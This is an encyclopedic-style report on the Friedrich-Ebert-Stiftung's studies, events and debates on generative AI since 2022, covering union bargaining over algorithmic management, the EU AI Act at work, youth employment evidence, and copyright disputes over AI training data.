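# The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung on generative AI since ChatGPT

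## The foundation and its work on generative AI

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES) is a German political foundation close to the Social Democratic Party (SPD) and the trade unions. It was founded in 1925 and named after Friedrich Ebert, Germany's first democratically elected president. It is the country's oldest political foundation, according to *100 years of the Friedrich Ebert Foundation* (2025) on the portal deutschland.de. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the foundation has published studies and commentaries and held debates on how generative AI affects office work, education and the livelihoods of writers and artists, and on how lawmakers should regulate the companies that build it.

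### Public money and party ties

German political foundations are each close to a party but not part of it. They run seminars, pay scholarships, commission research and keep offices abroad, mostly with federal money. The Deutscher Bundestag's parliamentary paper *Auslandsaktivitäten politischer Stiftungen aus Deutschland* (2025) names six: the FES, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (Christian Democrats), the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung (their Bavarian sister party), the Friedrich-Naumann-Stiftung (liberals), the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (Greens) and the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung (the Left). The list comes from deputies of the far-right AfD, who complain in the same passage that the foundations conduct their own foreign policy.

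In the foreword to the FES's annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2023*, chair Martin Schulz and managing board member Sabine Fandrych make the case for the system of political foundations. They argue that the foundations embody political pluralism because each one teaches how a different democratic current argues for its solutions, and anyone may attend. On 22 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the foundations' financing needed its own law, which came into force at the end of December 2023. The law makes funding conditional on support for the free democratic order and international understanding. The FES says it otherwise mostly continues the earlier practice.

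Federal ministries provided 186.7 million euros of the FES's 200.3 million euro income in 2024, about 93 per cent, according to its *Für Soziale Demokratie Jahresbericht 2025* (2026). The development ministry was the largest funder, with 90 million. The interior ministry paid 47.2 million for work inside Germany, which covers seminars, research commissions and the archive. Donations came to 566,000 euros. More than half of all spending, 110.7 million, went to international work.

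The annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 give these figures for the foundation's size:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, million euros | 202.0 | 200.4 | 204.1 |
| Offices abroad | 104 | 103 | 97 |
| Staff worldwide | 1,589 | 1,532 | 1,369 |
| Publications in Germany | 182 | 189 | 221 |

The budget has hardly changed, but the staff has shrunk by 220 people in two years. AI is a small part of the foundation's work. In the organisation chart of December 2025, digitalisation is one of twelve policy desks in the Berlin unit that advises politicians. Others include pensions, housing and migration.

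The foundation's ties to the party and the unions are clearest in its leadership. Schulz led the SPD and was its candidate for chancellor in 2017. One of his deputies, Anke Rehlinger, is the SPD premier of the Saarland, and the other, Reiner Hoffmann, used to head the DGB, the German trade union confederation. The foundation's archive also holds the records of the SPD's executive and of unions such as IG Metall.

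### The units that took up the subject

Much of the foundation's work on AI and employment comes from its Competence Centre on the Future of Work, or FES Future of Work, which it set up in Brussels in 2021. A conference agenda by FES Future of Work (2025) lists Knut Dethlefsen as the centre's director. The centre's regular partner is UNI Europa, the European federation of service-sector unions. Together they have funded research on AI and collective bargaining, the negotiation of pay and working conditions between unions and employers. The centre also runs a blog, *Technology, Employment and Wellbeing*. Several contributors to the issue in FES Future of Work's *News & Events* for March 2024 were doctoral students, so a blog post can carry much less weight than a study the centre commissioned.

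The foundation's Managerkreis, established in 1991, is a network of about 800 executives, entrepreneurs and self-employed people, with some members from unions, culture and public administration. It reorganised itself as an association in 2025. One of its five working groups deals with digital policy, and the Managerkreis publishes short papers, including one on the regulation of generative AI. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung says the network's job is to bring views from business into politics, so it is the most likely part of the foundation to offer an employer's view of the technology.

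The foundation's offices abroad choose their own angles on AI. Its department for Europe and North America works through about 35 offices, according to the foundation's *Über unsere Arbeit*. The Athens office published a policy brief in Greek on AI and work. The Budapest office and the Brussels centre held a film screening and debate on AI in Hungarian schools, and the Portuguese office held a similar event on AI and the job market. The foundation also publishes a journal, *International Politics and Society* (in German, *IPG-Journal*), which carries signed commentary on international affairs and is the foundation's main outlet for quick opinion.

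### Whose opinion it is

FES publications carry a standard notice in the imprint that the foundation does not necessarily share the views in the text. A typical example is in *Changing Working Lives*, a review of research on women and automation by Inga Sabanova (2025). She has an FES address, and the imprint lists her as responsible for content and editing. The notice therefore covers texts by the foundation's own staff as well as those it commissions from outsiders.

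On a strict reading, very little counts as "the FES position" on generative AI. The mission statement commits the foundation to an economy in which everyone gains from digital change, and to workers' rights and good work. Few people in German politics would object to the first commitment, and neither settles whether AI companies should pay a levy to authors or how the law should treat large models. Unsigned texts by a unit of the foundation come closer to an institutional view, though they commit that unit at most. Signed texts represent only the views of the people named.

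Steven Rolf, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wrote a briefing for the centre on China's rules for algorithms, which FES Future of Work's *Workers' Data Rights* page summarises. Rolf argues that strict regulation and ambitious industrial policy together give China a "formidable means of socially embedding the digital economy". His argument is not an endorsement of Chinese technology policy by the German Social Democrats' foundation. The foundation does, however, control whom it commissions and invites. A centre that plans its research with a union federation will get many studies of bargaining and few of, say, productivity, and that choice shows its priorities even where the conclusions are the authors' own.

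### Four terms

Generative AI is software trained on large amounts of existing material to produce text, images, sound or code. ChatGPT is the best-known example for text, and Stable Diffusion was an early one for images. The training material includes books, articles, pictures and music by people who mostly never agreed to its use, so copyright often comes up in the foundation's debates.

A foundation model is a large model that a company trains once on broad data and that many other products then run on, such as a chatbot, a translation tool or an assistant inside office software. The name is unrelated to foundations like the FES. The final text of the European law uses "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing.

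That law is the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. The proposal based most duties on a system's purpose, so software for screening job applicants faced stricter rules than a spam filter. But a foundation model has no single purpose, and the Commission wrote its draft nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. Lawmakers had to decide what to do about such models while the bill was already under negotiation.

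The European Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission settled much of this in trilogues, closed negotiations in which they agree on the wording of a law. The public usually learns the result but little of the argument, so outside groups try to get their proposals in before or during the talks. Several of the foundation's texts on regulation date from that period, when the law was not yet final.

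### From algorithmic management to generative AI

Before ChatGPT, the centre's work on AI dealt mainly with algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor or assess workers. At the LABOR.A conference in 2022, it held a session with UNI Europa called "AI becoming the second boss?". The organisers presented results of a joint survey on how much workers knew about these tools and their risks, and what employers did to limit the harm. While the AI Act was still a proposal, the centre also brought together union officials, researchers, companies and EU officials in Aachen. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, gave the keynote to a panel on trustworthy AI. According to the centre's summary, the panel's main lesson was that trustworthy AI at work needs transparency and co-determination, the German practice of giving employees a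 formal say in company decisions.

ChatGPT prompted the centre to broaden its focus. In an unsigned, undated commentary written while the EU was still negotiating its digital laws, FES Future of Work asks whether the EU will accept the new models "as a fait accompli" and try belatedly to manage some of the risks. It describes the existing legislative agenda as vital but "defensive", and calls for a European programme that also looks at the long-term effects on employment, creativity and education. The commentary is about as close as the centre comes to a programmatic statement on generative AI.

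Creative work was the clearest addition to the foundation's subjects. Software that writes scripts raises copyright questions that shift-scheduling software does not, and these brought composers, journalists and collecting societies onto platforms that had mostly hosted unions and labour researchers. The foundation also covered the new tools in its work on older subjects. FES Future of Work's *The gender gap in AI* gives the familiar examples of biased CV screening and adds that image generators tend to draw a "tech expert" as a man. By 2026 the centre was also giving considerable attention to who owns the infrastructure. FES Future of Work's *News and Events* for that summer includes a session on Francesca Bria's "Authoritarian Stack", a project that maps the firms, funds and politicians moving core functions of the state onto private platforms.

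The foundation continued to work on algorithmic management throughout this period. In mid-November 2026, the home page of FES Future of Work listed six current projects, none with generative AI as its named subject: the Authoritarian Stack, collective agreements on AI, workers' data rights, platform work, quality jobs, and AI and gender equality.

"AI" in the titles of the foundation's studies often means something older and more routine than a chatbot. Rolf's glossary in the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors* (2024) covers any system that managers use to hire, train, evaluate or discipline workers, from simple automation of one process to AI that takes over many managerial functions. Findings about these systems may also hold for generative AI, but that needs to be shown.

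### Outputs from 2023 to late 2026

Most of the autumn 2026 entries in this chronology come from FES Future of Work's *News and Events*. The Brussels centre is the organiser or publisher unless another office is named.

- 2023, event: FES Future of Work and the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for internet research, held a summer school for doctoral students on AI and the transformation of work.
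- March 2024, event: FES Future of Work and UNI Europa launched their joint project on AI and collective bargaining.
- 2024, study: Rolf's report described the main AI and management tools in European service work.
- 2024, survey: Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues, in *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, asked unions about their dealings with employers over AI.
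- June 2024, policy brief: Papulias, Karakiulaphē and Kaltsas (2024) wrote *Keimena gia tēn technētē noēmosynē kai tēn Ergasia* ("Texts on artificial intelligence and work") for the Athens office.
- October 2024, event: FES Future of Work brought artists, unions and policymakers together in Brussels over generative AI in creative work.
- December 2024, short paper: Kahancová (2024) presented the union survey for the Paris office in *Collective Bargaining Practices on Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Management*.
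- 2025, event: the centre and Open Future held a panel on generative AI and the value of journalism, research and art.
- September 2025, event: FES Future of Work hosted a debate on data protection and the Digital Omnibus, a Commission package to amend the EU's digital laws.
- December 2025, event: policymakers, unions and businesses met for FES Future of Work's *The Future of Quality Jobs and workplace AI* (2025), again with UNI Europa.
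- December 2025, study: Giovanni Gaudio and Justin Nogarede examined how ten EU countries enforce workers' data rights.
- December 2025, literature review: Sabanova published *Changing Working Lives*.
- March 2026, event: the Vienna Chamber of Labour and the Austrian union federation were partners in FES Future of Work's *Arbeit.digital Zukunftskonferenz* (2026), three days on work and digitalisation.
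- May 2026, publications: Payal Arora and Roberta Calegari wrote *Inside the black box*, on how people make algorithms, and Leevi Saari and Boxi Wu wrote *Chasing the AI cloud in Europe*, on the EU's AI sovereignty.
- September 2026, event: the centre held an evening in Krefeld on AI at work, "Mein Chef, die Maschine?" ("My boss, the machine?").
- September 2026, study: Marta Kahancová and five co-authors returned to AI and bargaining in European services, with a launch date of 12 October.
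- October 2026, publication: Eva Gengler wrote *Shaping the AI revolution?*, on women in the start-up world.
- October 2026, event: the centre invited participants to Sarajevo to discuss work, migration and technology in the Balkans.
- November 2026, event: the FES and the European Trade Union Confederation called a policy conference in Brussels on the EU's Quality Jobs Act.
- End of 2026, event: FES Future of Work announced "Who Will Do the Work?", a debate on AI that starts from a shortage of workers rather than of jobs.

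## Office work and education: bargaining, training and new tasks

The main answer of the foundation's Brussels centre to AI at work is that employees should negotiate how it is introduced. In *We need more collective bargaining on artificial intelligence in the workplace*, Oliver Philipp, a policy officer at the centre, argues that legislation is slow and leaves gaps that bargaining can fill. The EU's directive on platform work limits the data that apps may process about couriers and drivers, but it covers nobody else, and member states need years to write it into national law. He also thinks the AI Act lacks specific protections for people at work.

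Philipp also worries that managers know far more than their staff about what the software does. In the centre's 2022 survey with UNI Europa, only a third of employees knew about such tools and their use at their own workplace, and 47 per cent wanted strong collective agreements on technology and data protection. Philipp opens with ChatGPT and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, but nearly all the rest is about software that screens applicants and monitors staff.

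### What the union survey measured

The main evidence for the union side is the survey that the FES and UNI Europa released on 15 March 2024. Brunnerová and colleagues sent an online questionnaire in six languages to UNI Europa's member unions in 43 countries, and 148 trade unionists from 32 countries replied between May and September 2023. About half were national officers, and 71 per cent negotiated agreements themselves. Only 11 per cent were shop stewards or delegates in a company, who are the most likely to see new tools being introduced.

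The questions on bargaining drew 90 answers. Of these, 20 per cent reported a collective agreement that dealt with AI, 69 per cent had none and 11 per cent did not know. The 20 per cent amounts to about 18 people, and Philipp himself calls the survey non-representative. He gives the share without an agreement as 62 per cent, but in the report that is the share who consider AI a relevant topic for bargaining. The 42 per cent in the partners' headline covers everyone who was negotiating on AI in some form, including talks short of formal bargaining.

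| Topic | Finding, per cent of 90 answers |
|---|---|
| Compliance with privacy law | 43 already bargain on it |
| Working time and the right to disconnect | 27 already bargain on it |
| Software that tracks workers' activity | 26 already bargain on it |
| Right to challenge an automated decision | 68 do not yet, but want to |
| Advice from an outside data expert | 60 do not yet, but want to |
| Training for staff on new AI tools | 60 do not yet, but want to |

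Some of these figures have been mislabelled. UNI Europa's *New studies show 42 per cent of trade unions are already negotiating* (2024) presents the 27 per cent as those who see AI's largest impact in working time. The questionnaire asked only whether respondents bargained on a topic, wanted to, or did not want to.

In 2023, inexperience and other priorities kept unions from securing AI clauses more often than employers' open resistance did. Seventeen respondents said their agreements had no such clause because talks had only just begun, 12 said it was unnecessary so far or that other things came first, and seven blamed an employer's refusal.

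Very little of this concerns generative AI. The researchers in effect defined AI as algorithmic management for the survey. Of the 27 topics they listed, the clearest match for a tool like ChatGPT is "systems to generate automatic responses", with chatbots as the example, and it was among the topics that unions least wanted to negotiate. The questions on training, workload and job numbers could also apply to generative AI, but the answers don't show which technology respondents had in mind.

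The researchers also analysed 30 agreements that mention AI or algorithmic management. Half came from Spain, and manufacturing was the largest single sector, although the project is about services. Only six took effect in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. Of the 30 agreements, 22 mention training, 18 mention union involvement in new technology, three mention surveillance and one mentions the use of AI in recruitment, work organisation or assessment. Most clauses are general, but Norway's national basic agreement is more demanding. Companies must tell staff the purpose, practical consequences and expected duration of control measures, and disputes that the local parties cannot settle go to the national organisations.

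### The second wave of agreements

Bargaining has since dealt more directly with generative AI. In an interview for WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026), Birte Dedden of UNI Europa describes a wave of new agreements in Spain and Italy. She attributes the Spanish ones to a national framework that requires new agreements to include provisions on AI or digitalisation. She finds the Italian ones more interesting because they name the technology, such as AI agents in contact centres, and set rules for it. Unlike a general promise to consult, such clauses give a works council specific terms to check.

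Philipp warns in the same interview that even the best agreement is worthless if management ignores it. Dedden acknowledges that no one knows much about the effects. She sees productivity, stress and burnout all rising in contact centres, but gives no figures.

Counts of such agreements vary. Euronews (2025) reported in October that UNI Europa knew of 23 that mention algorithmic management, fewer than the 30 in the earlier sample, which included manufacturing firms. By either count, monitoring seems to be far more widespread than bargaining. According to WageIndicator's *AI, algorithmic management and collective bargaining in European services*, a notice of a conference talk in September 2026, 67 per cent of European employers monitor workers with AI or algorithmic management.

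### A bookshop, an airline and the translators

*AI and the Transformation of Work* (Lippert, Vieira and Beauvalet, 2023) contains three papers from the centre's summer school for doctoral students. Two are case studies of algorithmic management. Isabell Lippert interviewed three managers at a Canadian book chain, with about 4,800 store employees, that had adopted shift-planning software. A director told her it cut scheduling time by 75 per cent. Managers still reviewed and corrected the plans, and Lippert concludes that the software takes over only a small part of their work. But one manager said the new, shorter shifts made it hard to give anyone more than 25 hours a week. Lippert found the firm through the software maker's customer success stories and spoke to no shop staff, so the harm to them may well be greater than her paper suggests.

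Tiago Vieira describes a grimmer case, in which a European airline used an algorithm to choose 600 employees for dismissal after the pandemic and promised that the selection would be fair. In 22 interviews, workers and union representatives said it was unfair. Ninety per cent of those selected eventually left by mutual agreement. Vieira argues that the process destroyed trust and accountability even where relations had been good. The case is the best illustration in the foundation's material of why unions want a right to challenge automated decisions.

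Marion Beauvalet read what French and German unions had published on AI for managers and professionals. She found the unions fairly relaxed about AI. The French CFDT, for example, calls itself neither technophobic nor technophilic. Several unions still cited Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that computers could take over 47 per cent of American jobs, long after researchers had criticised it in detail.

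Beauvalet also cites a 2023 poll by the French institute IFOP, in which 68 per cent of those who used generative AI at work hid this from their superiors. These staff brought the tool in themselves, whereas the bargaining strategy assumes that the employer introduces a system and can be made to negotiate first. An agreement could still set out what staff may use and who answers for mistakes, but a right to consultation before introduction would come too late.

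The centre's blog covers translation, a profession that language software reached early. In her short essay *Behind the Screen*, Athina Fatsea writes that machine translation may affect translators' tasks and job quality more than their employment. She grants that the tools are quick, but calls them double-edged for job satisfaction. Translators whose rates are falling would probably find little comfort in the distinction between a worse job and a lost one. The same issue, which the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung lists on its site, includes a short essay by Zuzanna Kowalik of Warsaw's Institute for Structural Research with the hopeful title "From Deskilling Concerns to Upskilling Opportunities".

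### A lawyer and a Telekom manager

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2024) published three short essays by members and guests of its Managerkreis that February, two of which describe generative AI in daily use. Jan Mönikes, a lawyer in Berlin, reports that colleagues use ChatGPT and similar tools to adapt standard contracts, update templates, summarise judgments, correct briefs and translate legal texts. He writes that the gains in speed and quality are so large that even lawyers who usually distrust new technology hardly question these tools. A shortage of skilled staff makes the tools even more welcome.

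Mönikes expects no acute unemployment among lawyers, "unlike other occupational groups". Law is based on texts and has a systematic method, which helps the software produce useful results. But statutes are binding and courts make the final decision on what they mean, so a lawyer cannot use an answer that is merely inventive. He also expects AI to fail at normative questions for a long time.

This argument concerns legal judgment, so it supports the job security of people who are paid to exercise it. It does not extend to the summaries, corrections and template work on his list, which a firm can give to trainees and assistants. Mönikes does not discuss what happens to these workers, and he offers no employment figures.

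Lukas von Kohout, a vice president at Deutsche Telekom who writes in a personal capacity, sorts the company's uses of AI into three groups. Employees use open tools on their own initiative, such as Midjourney for images and ChatGPT for programming and research. The company also buys systems and adapts them for customer service, personnel administration and cyber defence. The cyber defence software looks for patterns in more than a billion data points a day. Finally, the company develops its own systems, including a language model for the telecoms industry, a joint project with Asian partners. Its customer chatbot, "Frag Magenta", dates from 2016, well before ChatGPT.

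Von Kohout lists three safeguards: an internal ethics policy, an independent data protection council that advises the board, and continuous training. He mentions neither the works council nor the union. According to FES Future of Work, the Brussels centre invited Giovanni Suriano, a member of Telekom's works council, to speak in its own bargaining session at the LABOR.A conference, so the foundation has hosted both sides of the company, but in separate debates.

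### The dispute in Barcelona

Global Progressive Mobilisation's *The Future of Work in the Age of Generative AI* is a recording of an FES panel held in Barcelona in April 2026, as part of a two-day gathering of social democratic and other progressive parties. The moderator named translation, visual design, gaming and administration as exposed to automation, deskilling and pressure on working conditions, but did not want to "buy too much into the hype" about a future without work. He was almost certainly Justin Nogarede of the Brussels centre, though the automatic transcript gives his surname as "O'Brien".

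Christian Kellermann, a senior researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, described the views of two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. David Autor hopes that generative AI will rebuild the middle class by letting less qualified people do tasks that used to need more training. Daron Acemoglu expects only small productivity gains across the economy. According to Kellermann, Acemoglu also sees a danger in making a task accessible to many more people, because they would compete with each other and their pay would not rise.

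Autor hopes that a clerk who can now draft a decent contract will move up. But every other clerk can now draft one too, so the price of a draft falls. Whether the clerk gains depends on how much more drafting customers want at the lower price, which researchers cannot learn from a study of one office. Kellermann himself complains that researchers in the field observe individual companies and extrapolate to whole economies, a step he thinks "just doesn't fly". He also noted that the two economists have since written a paper together on how to build "pro-worker AI".

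Kellermann is fairly pessimistic about distribution. He said that labour loses income share to capital in three out of four scenarios, but did not name the studies. He sees some consensus among researchers that the remedy is to create new tasks for people to do. He therefore warned the union audience that those who overprotect old jobs will probably not get the new tasks.

This is plausible in general, but it applies only weakly to what the unions actually demanded. In the 2023 survey, Brunnerová and colleagues found that only 18 per cent bargained over AI's effect on the number of jobs. Unions most wanted a way to challenge automated decisions, along with expert advice and training, and none of these stops a company from reorganising work. Kellermann also wanted more protection inside companies, beyond what he called "Sunday talks" about skills.

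Emma López, deputy spokesperson of the Spanish Socialist Workers' Party, rejected the idea that countries must choose between regulation and technology. She cited an OECD estimate that AI could add 8 per cent to GDP by 2035 and asked who would get the money. Kellermann agreed that some form of taxation should follow, but noted that capital moves abroad more easily than workers do.

### The AI Act at work and the missing directive

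On the panel, Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act, defended its protections for employees. The Act classes AI systems for hiring and managing workers as high-risk, so they must pass checks, for example on whether the training data lead to discrimination. These rules did not yet apply in April 2026. Employers must disclose the use of such systems. A ban on software that reads workers' emotions was already in force. Benifei stressed that the Act is "a floor", so national laws and collective agreements may go further, and recalled that some business organisations had fought to make it the upper limit.

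This conflicts less than it seems to with Philipp's finding that the Act contains no specific workplace protections. The Act regulates AI systems and how companies deploy them, but gives unions no general right to negotiate. Benifei acknowledged this when he explained why he had wanted a separate directive on AI at work. It would have covered mandatory safety and training requirements and a stronger role for unions and employers' associations, and extended to all employees the kind of rights that platform workers have. This gap in protection matters a good deal for generative AI, because a chatbot that helps staff write letters does not become high-risk just because they use it in an office.

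The directive has stalled, which Benifei blamed on the political situation in the EU. He told social democrats to turn to national legislation for now, and was confident that the revision of the AI Act then under way would leave the workplace protections alone. Other, more limited options remain at EU level. According to *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026), the Parliament adopted a report on algorithmic management at work in late 2025, and the Commission planned a Quality Jobs Act for the second half of 2026. The Commission's roadmap for that act concentrates on enforcing existing rules and allows only "targeted complementary measures" beyond them. This would be much less than the "AI Act for the workplace" that UNI Europa had asked for in March 2024.

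### Are entry-level jobs disappearing?

Several questions from the Barcelona audience were about young workers. Maha Abdel Nasser, a social democratic member of Egypt's parliament, thought the problem already extended beyond entry-level jobs to lawyers and accountants, the opposite of what Mönikes had expected two years earlier. Kellermann doubted the evidence, saying that there was only "one big study from Stanford" and that nobody had shown that AI, rather than the economic situation, was responsible.

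Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This is again a Stanford study, so on its own it would not have satisfied him. But the Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, also found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, with no discernible drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad sign that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, as Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

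Kellermann's first objection is weaker now that the evidence comes from more than one place. His second is still reasonable. A general slump should hit exposed and unexposed jobs alike, which is roughly what the Canadian data show. The French gap is harder to explain that way, although exposed occupations could have had other troubles in the same years. Most likely, AI has made it harder for some young people to get hired but has not yet reduced overall employment. This effect would be easy to miss in a survey of unions, because most of their members already have jobs.

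### Training and schools

Kellermann thought companies would regret cutting junior posts. Somebody has to judge the quality of a language model's output, and people learn to do that in junior posts. A firm that hires only experienced staff no longer helps to train the workers it depends on. He thought vocational training did not yet cover AI skills sufficiently and wanted it to include them early on. López also called for very fast education to keep young people from falling out of the labour market.

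In a 2019 text that Beauvalet's paper quotes, the German service union ver.di demands a legal right to lifelong learning and a state-supported programme of part-time further education. Collective agreements already cover training more than any other AI topic, perhaps because employers have the least reason to refuse it.

The Brussels centre has done much less on schools than on workplaces. In its summary of the Hungarian film debate, FES Future of Work writes that national strategies promise wider access to knowledge and less inequality, while schools lack money and staff, and centralisation leaves teachers little say. The organisers asked who AI in education is for. An underfunded school might be tempted to use software in place of the teachers it cannot find, but the summary contains no evidence on how Hungarian schools use AI or what pupils learn from it.

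In the third Managerkreis essay, Nathalie Sellmeijer, who wrote her doctorate on discrimination in AI models and now works at Volkswagen, gives a more concrete warning, using learning software in schools as an example. Developers usually test for bias by sex or ethnicity, she writes, but social background also predicts success at school, so they should check whether a program puts pupils from particular neighbourhoods at a disadvantage. A model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another, so a school buying such a program would need to know which measure the developer chose.

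## Creative and media work: consent, copyright and payment

Creative workers are now "competing with their own work", according to *Rebooting the debate* (2024), the unsigned page for a conference that the foundation's Brussels centre, FES Future of Work, held on 2 October that year. The centre accepts that language models may raise productivity, especially among less skilled workers, but argues that the way companies develop and deploy them worsens conditions for millions of people and favours employers and capital.

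Creative workers object that companies copied books, pictures and songs for training without asking or paying, and that the resulting models now compete with them for the commissions they live on. A remedy for the copying may do little about the competition, since a company could train only on licensed pictures and still sell a cheap substitute for an illustrator's work.

Speakers at that conference and at a second one on 14 October 2025 variously proposed collective bargaining, stronger authors' rights and payments outside copyright. A hypothetical freelance illustrator in Germany is a good test of these proposals. She draws book covers and magazine pictures, sells some of them through an agency and shows her work online. She has no employer and does not belong to a union. Her commissions have fallen since her clients began generating images with AI, and she suspects that several models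 were trained on her pictures.

### The mining exception and the opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research, and authors cannot object. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works they can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has reserved this use. For works on the internet, this reservation, or opt-out, must be machine-readable, for example an instruction in a website's code that keeps crawlers away.

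Neither article entitles authors to payment. Because an exception removes the need for permission, authors can't charge for granting it. In theory an author can opt out and then sell a licence, but this only works if a developer will pay for her pictures and she can tell when one has taken them without a licence. The AI Act requires model makers to respect opt-outs but doesn't require them to pay authors.

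COMMUNIA's *Rebooting the debate* (2024) reports that Paul Keller, policy director of the think tank Open Future, told the 2024 conference that the AI Act had upheld and reinforced both articles, but that creative workers whose content trains AI still needed some form of pay. Alex Agius Saliba, a social democratic member of the European Parliament, called pay the central issue and said "there is a gap here".

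Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, has tested the opt-out in court. He sued LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from an agency's website to check that the description matched the picture. The agency's site carried a reservation, and the higher regional court in Hamburg, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, treated that reservation as his own. The court still ruled against him in December 2025 because the reservation was not machine-readable, according to its *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025).

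The agency had written its reservation in ordinary language. The judges did not accept that a program able to compare pictures with captions in 2021 could also have interpreted long terms of use, according to heise online's *AI Training*. They also classed LAION's work as scientific research, even though companies can use the dataset too, and an opt-out has no effect against such research. They held that lawmakers had chosen not to require payment for uses under the exception. Kneschke's appeal is now before the Federal Court of Justice, which set a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). Its ruling is due on 17 December.

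The illustrator is in much the same position as Kneschke. She can put a machine-readable opt-out on her own site, but her agency and the magazines that print her work control their own sites. Opting out now also doesn't affect models that companies have already trained.

### Bargaining after the writers' strike

Ellen Stutzman was chief negotiator for the Writers Guild of America, the union of Hollywood's screenwriters, and later became executive director of its western branch. She told the 2024 conference that the producers had stonewalled until the writers began their 148-day strike in 2023. By her account, the contract they won defines AI's role as research, not writing. This protects writers' fees, because a producer who could call an AI draft a script might pay a writer only to revise it.

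Stutzman said that "there needs to be affirmative consent and transparency" for training. This was still a demand a year after the strike, so the contract had evidently not settled the issue.

Johannes Studinger, who heads the media and entertainment section at UNI Europa, wants AI to augment human work and finds it unacceptable for AI to displace what authors make. He said that unions were already negotiating over the use of AI to plan productions, which could save time and give workers more flexibility. Oliver Roethig, UNI Europa's regional secretary, stressed how creative workers, producers and investors divide productivity gains. In UNI Global Union's *How creative and cultural workers shape Generative AI* (2024), he also cites the American writers as a model for European unions, but few respondents to the 2023 union survey had an agreement on AI.

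The Hollywood model fits the illustrator badly. Screenwriters also move from job to job, but the big studios negotiate with one guild and sign one contract. She works for a changing list of publishers and magazines, none of which has to negotiate with a union about her work. EU competition law also treats her as a business, so a joint price list with other illustrators could count as a cartel. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines tolerate many collective agreements by self-employed people who work alone. This lowers the risk but does not give her anyone to bargain with.

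If illustrators did win such an agreement, an individual illustrator would have fairly little to prove, perhaps that a client had used a generated cover without saying so. Clients would provide the money by continuing to pay people for commissions. But the agreement would not bind the company that trained the model, and publishers that had not signed could generate as many covers as they liked.

The position paper *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes an approach that might help freelancers. Trusted intermediaries would represent guilds or syndicates of information producers, using software to manage their data jointly and estimate its value. A developer can ignore one illustrator who refuses access but would find it harder to ignore ten thousand. The guild would still need a legal right to refuse, so this form of bargaining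 depends on copyright.

### Consent, licences and the courts

Frédéric Young runs the Belgian branch of SACD, a society of dramatic authors and composers. At the 2024 conference he called AI training "the big steal", saying it exploits past and present creativity at once. Matthias Hornschuh, a composer and spokesman for the German Authors' Rights Initiative, was more concerned with incentives and said that knowledge work must remain worth doing. Portrait XO, an artist who began exploring AI in the early 2010s, asked how artists can consent to the use of their work.

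Someone at the conference also warned that a dysfunctional market endangers cultural diversity and that AI makes this worse, but it is unclear who. The foundation credits nearly the same remark to both Hornschuh and the Green MEP Alexandra Geese, while UNI Global Union, in an earlier version of the report, credits only Geese.

Under a consent rule, developers would have to ask authors before using their work, instead of leaving authors to opt out, and authors could require a licence fee in return. The practical difficulty is proving that a company used a work. Alexandra Bensamoun, a law professor at Paris-Saclay, addressed this problem in a keynote at the 2025 event. According to Open Future's *Sustaining original content in the age of generative AI* (2025), she proposed mediation before any lawsuit, court orders to disclose specific evidence while protecting trade secrets, and a rebuttable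 presumption of use. Under this presumption, if there were serious signs that a company had used a work, the company would have to show that it had not.

This presumption would help the illustrator a good deal, because at present she has to prove copying that happened on somebody else's servers. Under the presumption, a generated picture with a garbled version of her signature might be enough to shift the burden of proof. The developer would then pay her, as damages or as a licence fee, and she wouldn't need an employer or a union.

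She would need a lawyer, though. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, said at the same event that only large rightholders with big legal departments can defend their interests, and that the opt-out "isn't working". He also warned that nobody should be able to use copyright enforcement to censor the press. According to Hahn (2025), in *Fortbildung 2025*, a draft report in the Parliament proposed a register of opt-outs and a collective payment system to simplify licensing. The Commission was due to report on the directive by June 2026, but in November 2026 the EU's highest court was still working from the 2019 text of Article 4.

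The collecting society GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, has done better in court than Kneschke, winning twice at the Munich Regional Court I. In November 2025 the court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its model stored song lyrics in a way that let users reproduce them. That ruling was under appeal when the court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno on 31 July 2026, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*. *Klage der Gema* (Rath 2026) describes Suno as an American music generator with about two million paying subscribers. Under the judgment, which CMS notes is not final, Suno must stop using the songs without consent, disclose information and pay damages.

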